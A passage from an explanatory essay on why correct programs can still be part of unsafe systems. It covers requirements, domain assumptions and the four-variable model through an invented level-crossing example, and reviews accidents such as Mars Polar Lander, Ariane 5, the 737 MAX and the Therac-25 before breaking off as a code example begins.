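| Gate is fully down | 40 s | 40 s |
| Train reaches the crossing | 50 s | 33 s |

The slower train arrives ten seconds after the gate has closed, and the faster one arrives when the gate is about a third of the way down. Yet the computer receives the same input and sends the same output at the same moment in both cases, so its logs would be identical. Any test or proof that uses only the inputs and outputs must therefore produce the same result for both trains. A result of "safe" would be wrong for the faster train, and repeating the test would not change this.

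The missing assumption is easy to work out. A train at speed *v* takes 1,500/*v* seconds to arrive, and the gate needs 40 seconds from the sensor's signal, so

1,500/*v* ≥ 40, which gives *v* ≤ 37.5 m/s (135 km/h).

More generally, the limit is the sensor's distance divided by the sum of the waiting time and the falling time. The software sets only the waiting time. If ice slows the gate so that it takes 25 seconds to fall, the limit drops to about 27 m/s, and even the slower train arrives too soon. If a track crew reinstalls the sensor 300 metres closer to the crossing, the limit drops to 30 m/s. Testing the program would not detect either change.

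Incorrect output can also be safe. A program that waited only 25 seconds would fail its test but would still protect the crossing from trains travelling at up to about 43 m/s.

A limit of 37.5 m/s leaves no safety margin, because the gate finishes closing just as the train arrives. A car that slipped under the gate a second earlier would be on the tracks. Under US federal rules (eCFR), a crossing's warning system has failed if it does not indicate an approaching train at least 20 seconds before the train arrives. If the invented crossing's warning lights start flashing when the gate starts to fall, a train must take at least 50 seconds to reach the crossing, which lowers the speed limit to 30 m/s even though the program has not changed.

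Very slow trains cause a different problem. At 5 m/s, a train takes five minutes to arrive. By then the gate has been down for more than four minutes, and some drivers will have lost patience and driven around it. The gate is correctly down when the train arrives, but a car may be on the crossing anyway. The Federal Highway Administration lists "warning time and system credibility" among the factors in choosing train detection equipment.

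Australia's rail safety regulator, ONRSR (2021), included train speed on the approach among the factors behind short warnings at crossings. One remedy is a constant-warning-time circuit, which estimates a train's speed and distance and uses them to time the warning. On the invented crossing, it would wait 30 seconds before starting the warning for the slower train and about 13 for the faster one, giving 20 seconds' warning of each. The designers could then remove the speed limit, but they would instead have to assume that a train does not speed up much after the circuit has made its estimate.

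### Requirements, specifications and domain knowledge

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two researchers in software engineering, described the gap in general terms in a 1997 paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. They distinguished three kinds of statement, which students still learn from pages such as the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*. A requirement, R, describes the world as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. Domain knowledge, K, describes how the world is whatever the machine does. Some of it may be mistaken, so people also call it domain assumptions. A specification, S, describes what the machine must do, using only events and states that the machine shares with the world, such as a signal on a wire. Engineers have finished the job when

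K, S ⊢ R.

The symbol ⊢ means that R can be deduced from K and S with no other facts. For the arrival of one train at the crossing, the three are:

- R: the gate is down when the train reaches the crossing.
- S: the computer orders the gate down 30 seconds after the sensor's signal.
- K: the sensor signals as the train passes the 1,500-metre mark, the gate is down within 10 seconds of the order, and no train averages more than 37.5 m/s from the sensor to the crossing.

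The gate is then down within 40 seconds, and the train takes at least 40 seconds to arrive, so R follows. R no longer follows if any one of the three statements in K is removed.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains why this has to be a deduction. Suppose the crossing is on a branch line where no train happens to exceed 30 m/s. Then the sentence "if the computer does its job, the gate will be down in time" is true, even if nobody has written a word about speed. But it is true because of how fast the trains run, which makes it a claim about the world that nobody has examined. Anyone who tries to deduce R from the written statements alone will find that they need a limit on train speed, and will have to write it down.

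Jackson gives the example of a lift. A sensor in the shaft switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that stops the motor as soon as the sensor switches on will leave the car 0.25 inches below the floor. If a worn brake let the car rise 11 inches (an invented figure), the same program would leave it 2.75 inches too high, and passengers could trip.

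The domain knowledge also has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is working. Jackson warns that this can be very hard to predict, especially for traffic patterns and human habits. For example, a survey of drivers at a crossing before a gate was installed would not have shown how many would drive round the gate.

Zave sums up the paper by writing that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing". This fits the crossing, where the customer wants the gate down when a train arrives and does not care about the 30 seconds, which are just one way to achieve that.

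### The condition in the four-variable model

The four-variable model makes the same point with more detail about the equipment. In it, *m* and *c* are the physical quantities that the system monitors and controls, and *i* and *o* are the software's inputs and outputs. Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, call the relations IN for the input devices, SOF for the software and OUT for the output devices. NAT, for nature, covers the limits set by physics and by systems already installed, and REQ is the system requirement. Software is acceptable if, for all *m*, *i*, *o* and *c*,

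IN(*m*, *i*) and SOF(*i*, *o*) and OUT(*o*, *c*) and NAT(*m*, *c*) together imply REQ(*m*, *c*).

In words, everything that could happen with these devices, this software and this environment must satisfy the requirement. Each variable stands for a whole history, so the condition can account for delays. At the crossing, *m* is the train's position, *i* is the sensor's signal, *o* is the command to the gate, and *c* is the gate's angle. REQ is the requirement that the angle is zero whenever a train is on the crossing.

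Suppose NAT includes trains at 45 m/s. Then in one possible history, the sensor, the program and the gate all work as described, but a train is on the crossing at 33 seconds while the gate is half open. That history violates REQ, so the software is unacceptable even though it does what its programmers intended. If NAT only includes speeds up to 37.5 m/s, perhaps because every train already has a speed limiter, the same software is acceptable. SOF alone is therefore not enough to decide whether the software is acceptable.

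If the gate jams, OUT no longer describes its behavior, so any software satisfies the condition. Parnas and Madey accept this because, they argue, software cannot be expected to meet the system's requirements with a broken device. That standard is fair to the programmers, but the train still arrives at an open crossing. Parnas and Madey suggest writing additional "fail-soft" versions of the condition that assume less about the devices and require less of the system.

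At the crossing, a fail-soft requirement might be that a train stops if the gate does not close. Suppose the computer detects that the gate is still open 40 seconds after the sensor's signal. A train at 30 m/s is then 300 metres away, but braking at 0.5 m/s² it needs 900 metres to stop. To leave enough room, the computer would have to command the gate to close within 10 seconds of the signal instead of 30. Planning for a gate failure therefore changes what the program should do even when the gate works.

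Patcas, Lawford and Maibaum (2015), in *Implementability of requirements in the four-variable model*, found the condition too weak even when nothing breaks. In one example, a program must double a number. The designers know that the incoming voltage never exceeds 2.49 volts, which the converter should turn into 127, so they store the result in eight bits, which hold numbers up to 255. But the converter is slightly inaccurate and sometimes produces 128. The doubled value, 256, does not fit, so the program fails or returns a wrong number. The condition still holds because it tests only the histories that run through to a result, and those are acceptable. Parnas and Madey's definitions prevent part of this problem by requiring SOF to cover every possible input, but the condition alone does not.

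Patcas and colleagues call this approach "angelic" because it assumes a good outcome whenever one is possible. They replace it with a "demonic" version, which rejects a design if any possible combination of readings and device behaviour leads to a bad result or no result. The demonic version is the right choice for a crossing, because a program that sometimes crashed before lowering the gate would not protect drivers.

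### When no program can be safe

An inaccurate sensor can make it impossible to write acceptable software, as with the reactor that had to shut down at 3 volts. A combination of sensors and actuators can do the same. Patcas and colleagues used the stricter version to prove a condition that covers both cases. The sensors must produce a reading for every state in the requirement, and for each reading there must be an output whose possible physical effects are all acceptable in every state that could have produced that reading. They checked an earlier version of the proof with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

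For example, suppose trains approach the crossing at 25 to 45 m/s, so they arrive between 60 and 33.3 seconds after passing the sensor, which reports only that a train has passed. To limit drivers' waiting time, the railway adds a second requirement that the gate must not start to fall more than 40 seconds before the train arrives. The computer must then order the gate to close within 23.3 seconds of the signal for the fastest train, but wait at least 20 seconds for the slowest. The computer can't distinguish fast trains from slow ones, but any wait between 20 and 23.3 seconds works for both.

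Now suppose the gate takes anything from 10 to 15 seconds to fall, depending on the wind. For the fastest train, the computer must order the gate down within 18.3 seconds, in case the gate is slow. For the slowest train, it must still wait 20 seconds. No program can meet both requirements, so the railway has to fit a better gate, measure the speed of the trains, slow the fastest ones down or let the road close for longer.

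Neither device would cause this alone. The simple sensor would be good enough if the gate always took 10 seconds, and the variable gate would be good enough if the sensor also measured speed, because the computer could then choose a different wait for each train. An engineer who checked either device while assuming the other was perfect would therefore approve it. Patcas and colleagues give an abstract example of the same problem, in which the input devices and the output devices each pass a separate check but no software can work with both.

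Their mathematics also yields the least restrictive specification, the one that permits every acceptable program. For the crossing with the 10-second gate, that specification would be to wait between 20 and 23.3 seconds. Programmers would then know how much freedom they had. When told only to wait 30 seconds, they could not tell whether 29 would be dangerous.

Experts can miss conditions like these. Heitmeyer's group at the US Naval Research Laboratory turned Leveson's example into a standard problem for comparing methods of proof, with several tracks and trains in both directions. The safety requirement was that the gate be down whenever a train is in the crossing. A second requirement kept the gate up when no train was near, since otherwise a designer could solve the problem by leaving the gate down permanently. Heitmeyer and Lynch report in *The Generalized Railroad Crossing* that the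 original problem statement was ambiguous, so each group of researchers solved a slightly different problem. The statement also set no lower limit on the permitted closing time before a train arrives. They calculated that this time must be at least the gate's falling time plus the difference between the slowest and fastest journey times from the sensor, plus a tiny technical allowance. With the invented figures, and ignoring that allowance, the minimum is 10 + 26.7 = 36.7 seconds for the good gate, which is within the 40 allowed, and 41.7 seconds for the slow gate, which is over the limit.

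The original requirements were about the trains and the gate and never mentioned the computer. When Heitmeyer and Lynch first rewrote them in a form suited to proofs, they mistakenly specified part of what the computer should do instead. After noticing this, they went back to requirements about the trains and the gate, and then proved separately that the version suited to proofs implied the original requirements.

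### Is it enough to verify the program against a good specification?

A software engineer could fairly object that nobody can build a large system if everyone has to think about everything. In the engineer's view, people who understand trains should work out the right waiting time, and programmers should prove that the program waits that long. If the specification is right, that proof should be enough.

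Computer scientists have a method for this called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part of a system comes with a guarantee and the assumptions it depends on. The gate's makers might guarantee that it falls within 10 seconds, assuming it has power and the wind is below gale force. The programmers guarantee that the computer orders the gate to fall 30 seconds after the signal, assuming the computer has power. The signalling department guarantees that no train exceeds 37.5 m/s. Someone then proves that the guarantees together imply the safety requirement, and that each assumption is either another part's guarantee or an accepted fact. Each team can then verify its own part and ignore the rest.

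This is a good answer, and it limits what Leveson's argument can show. With such a proof, the software team only has to supply evidence from testing the computer's outputs. Jackson sees this separation as a main purpose of a specification, since it lets programmers reason about a program without mentioning the environment or the customer's requirement.

But the proof that joins the guarantees together is a proof about the whole system. Without it, the choice of 30 seconds is unjustified. Earl Boebert, a computer security engineer, described proofs about programs as fragments of proofs about systems. A fragment can be sound and still be useless without the rest of the proof.

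Somebody also has to keep the proof up to date. If the railway buys faster trains ten years later and raises the speed limit to 45 m/s, the program will still pass every test and the gate will still fall in 10 seconds. But the people who set the limit may not know that the crossing's safety depends on it, and nothing in the software team's work would alert them.

If two parts of a system are each guaranteed to work if the other does, it does not follow that either works, since both could fail together. The reasoning becomes valid if both parts start correctly and each keeps its guarantee for the next moment as long as the other has kept its own up to now. Control loops need this stronger form because the computer and the process continually affect each other, and closed-loop proofs rely on similar reasoning.

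### The quarrel over "software safety"

Another objection is that the whole subject is confused, because software cannot be safe or unsafe. Leveson came to hold this view herself, although she had titled her 1986 survey "Software Safety: Why, What, and How". In a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, she lists the idea that software itself can be unsafe as the first misconception to correct. She writes that software cannot catch fire or explode. It "simply releases bits", and only physical things do damage. She notes that safety engineers sometimes say "software system safety" to avoid the misunderstanding.

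The weaker of her two arguments is that harm usually requires physical energy, which software lacks. This is hard to reconcile with her definition in *Safety III*, from the same year, which counts any loss that the people concerned care about. A program that publishes a hospital's patient records can cause a serious loss with almost no physical energy.

The better argument is that the same software can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. Leveson compares it to a gun, which endangers nobody when fired in an empty desert but endangers people when fired in a crowded shopping mall, although the gun, its reliability and the pull on the trigger are the same. Likewise, the crossing program is safe on a line limited to 30 m/s but unsafe on a line where trains run at 45 m/s.

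Calling a program safe is still meaningful if the claim names the conditions. "This program is safe for a crossing with this gate and this sensor, where trains stay below 37.5 m/s" is a definite claim that someone could prove. A supplier who advertises a "safe" gate controller without naming the conditions tells the railway almost nothing, and a manager who hears that safety is a property of software may hand responsibility for safety to the software department.

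So Leveson changed her vocabulary more than her position, although she is harsher in the column about what checking a program can achieve. She writes that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen over 40 years involved faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements.

Jackson had put it differently in 1997, giving the Therac-25 radiation machine as an example of failures caused by "relatively straightforward programming errors" and citing Leveson's own investigation with Turner. Both can probably be right, because Leveson traces such errors back to inadequate requirements. But that makes her claim hard to test, since after almost any harmful bug, someone can point to an unwritten requirement that would have ruled it out. The argument about the crossing shows only that a correct program can be part of an unsafe system, which would be true even if most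 accidents came from bugs.

### Proofs about the system have conditions too

A proof about the crossing, like a proof about the program, is only as good as the assumptions around it. K is a set of statements that someone believes about trains, gates and sensors. Jackson points out that the physical world, unlike a computer, has no official manual, and that any general statement about it may have an unlimited number of exceptions. For example, a gate falls within 10 seconds unless it is icy, a lorry has bent it, or a child is hanging from it.

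Leveson makes the same argument against formal methods in the 2020 column. She writes that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent, and that no complete discrete mathematical model of a complex physical system exists. She is equally doubtful about simulation, which tests only the situations its designers thought of. Her criticism also applies to what she asked for in 1986, because relating a computer's inputs to the behaviour of the whole system requires a description of that system, and the description may be wrong.

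The requirement may also be wrong. "The gate is down when the train arrives" stands in for what people care about, that the train does not hit anyone. If a car stalls on the tracks as the gate closes, the requirement is met but the car is still in the train's path. A better requirement would mention the car, and K would then need statements about how drivers behave, which are much less certain than statements about how fast a gate moves.

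Researchers can remove some of these doubts. Heitmeyer and Lynch proved their result first for a simplified gate with four states (up, going down, down and going up), and then for a gate that moves continuously between 90 degrees and zero. Engineers can check other assumptions by measurement. A railway can record how fast its trains pass the sensor, time the gate in January, and have the computer sound an alarm when the gate is late. But no method of proof can find an assumption that nobody thought to write down.

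A proof about the system is therefore also conditional, but it is more useful than a test of the output because it includes the speed limit it depends on, while a report that the program passed all its tests does not. The signalling department can enforce a written limit, an inspector can check whether it still holds, and the people who order faster trains may learn that it matters.

Leveson wrote in 1986 that an engineer who treats the computer as a stimulus-response device has "no way to verify" the safety of the system. This is true if the engineer's only evidence is inputs and outputs, because those are the same for both trains at the crossing. A team that tests only outputs can still verify safety if it works within a sound proof about the whole system. Leveson's claim also applies less strongly to some machines. If a program keeps the crossing gate down permanently, the gate is down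 for every train at any speed, and testing the program's output comes close to proving that. The team would still have to assume that the gate works as commanded and that drivers put up with a road that never opens.

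## Accidents in which the software did what was specified

Accident records can give a rough idea of how often a correct program is involved in an accident, but real accidents are harder to classify than the invented level-crossing example. A single accident may involve a broken sensor, a missing requirement and a programming mistake, and investigators can disagree about which to call the cause.

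Leveson's 1986 survey included two examples from military aircraft. In one, an F-18 fired a missile from its wing, and a computer program signalled the retaining mechanism to close before the missile had enough thrust to clear the wing. The missile stayed attached with its motor burning, and the aircraft went violently out of control. Someone had wrongly estimated how long the thrust would take to build up.

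The other aircraft was a B-1A bomber undergoing maintenance on the ground. Mechanics had fitted a device to stop the weapons-bay door from moving. While it was in place, someone in the cockpit pressed the "close" switch. The computer issued the command, but the door did not move. Two hours later the mechanics finished and removed the device, and the door closed. Nobody was hurt. Engineers later changed the software to discard any command that the door had not completed within a set time.

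Both stories came from a 1984 study by Frola and Miller. They show false assumptions about a rocket and a door, but Leveson told each in a few sentences without quoting the specification, so a reader cannot confirm that either program followed it exactly. Later accidents are better documented.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999 during its descent. The lander had to cut its engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, or the thrust could tip it over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor, which the software read every 10 milliseconds. Two "contact" readings in a row from any one leg counted as touchdown.

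The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could make the sensors briefly signal contact. To guard against failed sensors and false signals, the system requirements prohibited any use of the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height later changed to 40 metres. According to *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the report of a board appointed by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the software specification omitted this prohibition, although it included the requirements around it.

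The program began reading the sensors long before landing, as both documents required. If the jolt produced two contact readings in a row, the program stored "touchdown" for that leg and never cleared it. About a minute later, at 40 metres, it checked whether any sensor was stuck on. None was, because the jolt was over, so the program acted on the stored value and shut down the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

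A jolt of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings. A shorter one may too, depending on when it starts, and a 16-millisecond jolt has a six in ten chance of doing so. When engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander at Mars-like temperatures, the longest jolts lasted 26.5 and 25 milliseconds, so the same program would have cut the engines both times.

The software met its own specification but violated the system requirement. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* counts the loss among accidents in which every component satisfied its requirements, while the board called the fault a software error. The software specification mattered more for testing, because the testers took their cases from it. They did test a sensor that was stuck on permanently, and the program handled it correctly.

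Some of the engineers had seen the jolt in a leg test on 16 June 1997, but the software team reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In June 1998 a test of the legs and software together could have exposed the problem, but the sensors were wired wrongly. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to check it, but they did not unfold the legs again. The fault was discovered when an engineer testing the 2001 lander pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines shut down.

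This resembles the professional gap Leveson described, but it separated software engineers from mechanical engineers as well as from system engineers. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board had to infer the cause, but JPL reported "little doubt" about it.

### Ariane 5

The Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 30 seconds after lift-off. It carried two identical inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, to measure its motion and orientation. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, including a routine that aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, this routine kept running until about 40 seconds into the flight so the crew could resume a countdown quickly after a late hold. The routine served no purpose on Ariane 5, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software.

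The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which has a maximum of 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value exceeded the limit. Under the specification, a unit that detected any such error had to report it, store the details and shut down its processor. The backup unit did this, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

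*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Inquiry Board's report, states that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it". It traces the shutdown rule to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Switching to the backup makes sense when a unit fails because a part has worn out, but on Flight 501 the backup had already shut down for the same reason as the main unit.

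The false assumption about the rocket was that the velocity value would stay small. Engineers had found seven variables whose conversion could fail in this way, but they protected only four. They wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent, and they believed the other three values had physical limits or a large margin. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on it. When investigators later simulated the real trajectory, the software failed in the same way.

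Ariane 5 is only partly an accident of this kind. The shutdown followed the specification, but leaving the conversion unprotected was a design decision, and the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board blamed "specification and design errors in the software". Protecting that one conversion would probably have saved the rocket, even if the specification had stayed the same.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). It added software called MCAS to counter this. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original design. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose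 down. The pilots could stop or reverse this with switches, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots brought it back up more than 20 times in six minutes. The aircraft then crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed after its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right, and 157 people died.

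Indonesian investigators found that MCAS had relied on a single sensor, and they also blamed training and maintenance (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Their final report listed nine contributing factors, according to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019). The readings were already wrong when the software acted, so not every part worked. But MCAS responded to the false angle as its designers meant it to respond to a true one.

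Boeing's assumptions about the pilots were also wrong. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), it assumed that a crew would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and correct it immediately. It checked this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate a false sensor reading, which would also have made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews had to deal with all of this at once. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that they "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would".

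On the flight just before the Lion Air accident, different pilots had the same false reading on the same aircraft, cut off the electric trim and landed safely. They cut off the trim only after several nose-down movements, and they also worked through three checklists. A crew could therefore respond as Boeing had assumed, but a design that depends on every crew doing so is a poor one. Boeing had classed the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", partly because it expected the pilots to respond correctly.

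### A driverless car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to get out of traffic. That response is sensible after a scrape with another car, but dangerous if someone is under the vehicle. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after this kind of collision.

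The software's perception errors contributed a great deal to the accident. It misclassified the crash and lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were visible to one of the car's cameras. With an accurate picture of the scene, the car would probably have stayed still. But a stricter rule, that the car must not move after hitting a person until someone has checked where that person is, could have protected her even though the software had lost track of her. Pulling over was reasonable given the computer's picture of the scene but terrible in the actual situation, so it makes little sense to ask whether the output alone was correct.

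### Studies that count causes

A few accidents cannot show how common such accidents are. In *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, Leveson claims that almost all software-related accidents over two decades can be traced to flawed requirements. She gives examples, such as an F-16 whose computer carried out a test pilot's command to raise the landing gear while the aircraft was on the runway, but she does not say how many accidents she considered or how she chose them.

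She cites Robyn Lutz's study, published in the early 1990s, of software errors on the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz read the reports on 387 errors found during integration and system testing. She traced each one from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to weaknesses in how people had done the work. Most of the errors that could have endangered the spacecraft came from differences between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the spacecraft. Very few were coding mistakes confined to one module.

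That is good evidence that requirements cause trouble, but weaker evidence about what causes accidents. Programmers normally test each module before integration, which would have removed many simple coding mistakes before Lutz's sample began. Her sample also consisted of errors found by testing, so it left out the missed errors that lead to accidents.

The UK Health and Safety Executive looked at events that had actually happened. In *Out of Control*, first published in 1995, it assigned one primary cause to each of 34 incidents involving control systems:

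| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 21% |

Specification was the largest category, with three times as many incidents as design and implementation. But the 34 incidents were those the regulator knew about, in control systems of many kinds, rather than a random sample, and the Executive itself warned against generalising from so few. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share for specification could plausibly be anywhere between about 29 and 61 per cent. Jones's figures for British chemical plants came from reports to the same regulator and look similar, so the two counts may well overlap.

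More recently, Lorraine Prokop of NASA categorised 55 aerospace software incidents in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* (2024). She attributed about 40 per cent to missing code, a category that included missing requirements and situations nobody had anticipated. This again makes omissions a major cause, but 40 per cent is far from "almost all". Her sample favours incidents serious or famous enough for someone to have written about them.

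Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Leveson counts it as a requirements flaw if the specified behaviour is unsafe, if the requirements omit something needed for safety, or if the software does something dangerous beyond what the requirements describe. Many people would call the last of these a bug, and counting it under "implementation" would greatly reduce the share of the same accidents attributed to requirements.

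Choosing one cause per accident is also partly arbitrary, as Leveson shows with an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The flight was cleared to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, and a pilot typed "R" into the navigation computer. The chart used that letter for Rozo, but the computer used it for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations, including pilot error, poor training, a mismatch between chart and computer, and the lack of an international standard. Each could explain the wrong turn, and the accident would be classified differently depending on which one was chosen.

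None of these studies can show how the risk from a wrong requirement compares with the risk from a bug, because nobody records how many systems had each kind of fault and ran for years without harm. The counts do support the narrower conclusion that checking programs against their specifications would have missed a substantial share of these problems.

### When the program itself was wrong

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is the best-known evidence that ordinary coding faults can kill. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients overdoses, and several of them died. The machine could deliver a weak electron beam directly, or a far stronger beam that first had to strike a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each beam.

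Leveson and Turner investigated the accidents and identified two programming faults. In Tyler, Texas, an operator entered the code for X-rays and quickly corrected it to electrons. The program took about eight seconds to set up the magnets and could miss a correction typed during that time, so different parts of the machine ended up set for different treatments.

The other fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. The program used a one-byte variable to show that it still had to check the turntable. It should have set the variable to a fixed non-zero value, but it added one on each pass. A byte can hold only 256 values, so the variable rolled over to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place.

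Both were errors in the program's output, and checking the program alone could in principle have found them. An attempt to prove that the program never turned on the beam without checking the turntable would have failed because of the byte that rolled over. That attempt would have been valuable even if it did not cover the rest of the clinic.

The system-level view also explains part of the Therac-25 overdoses. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had a similar editing fault, but it hurt nobody because independent hardware interlocks stopped the beam. The Therac-25's designers left those interlocks out and relied on software. Either fixing the bugs or including the interlocks could have prevented the overdoses, so Leveson's argument does not justify spending less on finding bugs.

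### Why more computers do not cure a wrong requirement

Comparing duplicate parts could have helped on the 737 MAX. Its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed by 20 degrees or more, and the software could have been designed not to act when they did. But three computers running the fault rule from the reactor Kletz described would all have held the cooling water at a low flow, and a majority vote would have confirmed that output.

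In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor, and had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

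Each program was very reliable, and six of them never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight of the 27 failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 per cent level. Programs written separately still tended to fail on the same inputs, probably because some parts of the problem were hard for all the programmers.

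The experiment shows that engineers cannot simply multiply the failure rates of separately written programs to find the chance that all of them fail together, although they could do so for the shell's two independent firing circuits. Several versions may still be safer than one. The experiment used students and a single problem, so it does not give a failure rate for industrial software.

A wrong requirement is worse than a shared coding mistake because it affects even programs with no coding mistakes. Knight and Leveson counted a program as wrong when its answer differed from that of a reference program for the same specification. If the specification had called for a launch in the wrong circumstances, all 27 programs could have followed it without recording a failure. Separate teams sometimes escape a bad specification by luck. For example, a second team on Ariane 5 might have stored the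 velocity value in more bits, and its unit would have kept working. But if the specification both teams use omits the trajectory, there is little reason to expect either team to allow for it.

Redundancy also adds software, which has to compare the versions, choose which to use and switch between them. Leveson cites a 1988 account by Mackall of a NASA experimental aircraft that flew with two versions of its control system. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the redundancy management system, which the designers had added to protect against software errors. The much simpler control software worked perfectly.

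## Deriving software requirements from system hazards

Neither voting between programs nor more testing can correct a wrong requirement. In the 1980s several researchers therefore tried to derive safety requirements from the hazards themselves. They started with the harm, worked back through the machinery and the people to the computer, and wrote down what the computer had to do, or never do, to prevent it. Leveson's group at Irvine called its collection of techniques Murphy. Leveson expected the approach to be useful where failures differ greatly in their consequences and only a few can lead to catastrophe, because engineers can concentrate on those few.

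Kletz's reactor shows one advantage of working backward from a hazard. The team starts with "the reactor overheats", traces that to "too little cooling water during the reaction", and then to "the computer leaves the water valve nearly shut". They can then search the program for every instruction that could leave the valve where it is, including the fault rule. To find the same problem by working forward from possible faults, they would have to think of a false low-oil signal from the gearbox arriving just after the catalyst is added.

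### A fault tree for a hospital ward

Engineers developed fault tree analysis in the 1960s to study the safety of the Minuteman missile. The analyst draws a separate tree for each hazard, writing the undesired event at the top of a page and its possible direct causes on the next line. The causes are joined by OR if any one is enough to produce the event, or by AND if all must happen together. The analyst then does the same for each cause, stopping at events whose probability is known or that cannot be broken down further.

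Leveson's tree for the patient-monitoring system begins with "wrong treatment administered", which can include no treatment at all. Some events in the tree below are hers, and the rest are invented.

- Wrong treatment administered (either of these)
  - The system reports vital signs outside the limits when they are normal (any of these)
    - The sensor fails
    - The doctor sets the wrong limits
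    - The computer misinterprets a good reading
  - Vital signs go outside the limits and nobody acts in time (either of these)
    - The alarm sounds but the nurse does not respond
    - No alarm sounds AND no nurse happens to look in
      - Reasons for no alarm (any of these): the sensor fails, the doctor sets the wrong limits, or the computer fails to raise the alarm

An analyst can assign probabilities to hardware and human failures. Suppose the sensor is dead in one emergency in 1,000, and no nurse looks in soon enough in four emergencies out of five. If the two failures are independent, both occur in one emergency in 1,250. Leveson doubted that this arithmetic suited software, so "the computer fails to raise the alarm" gets no probability. That event marks the software interface, where the fault tree moves from events on the ward to events in the program, and the analyst starts writing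 requirements there.

Leveson listed five kinds of control fault to look for at this interface. The ward examples and the requirements in the table are invented.

| Kind of control fault | On the ward | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A required function is missing or gives no answer | The program stops checking bed 7 after a nurse corrects the patient's name | A separate timer sounds if any bed goes unchecked for a minute |
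| The program does something wrong, or does it when it should not | It cancels an alarm that nobody has answered | Only a nurse at the bedside can cancel an alarm |
| Events happen at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It moves on to the next bed before sending the alarm, and the nurse goes to the wrong patient | Each alarm carries the bed number stored with the reading |
| The program fails to recognise a hazardous condition | Blood pressure falls steadily but stays just inside the limit | The alarm also sounds when pressure falls by a set amount in ten minutes |
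| The program recognises the condition but responds wrongly | It prints a line in a log | The alarm sounds at the nurses' station |

A programmer told only to "sound an alarm when the pulse passes 120" would have had no reason to write any of these. The separate timer is outside the program because a stopped program cannot report that it has stopped.

### Reasoning backward through the code

Once the program is written, the analysis can continue into its code. According to Cha's *A safety-critical software design and verification technique* (1991), Leveson and Harvey adapted fault trees to code, and Taylor did the same independently. The analyst assumes that the program has just produced the dangerous output, or failed to produce a vital one, and works backward one statement at a time to find what must have been true before each.

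This invented fragment checks one patient every 30 seconds. The sensor supplies a pulse and a flag, `ok`, that shows whether the reading is good.

```
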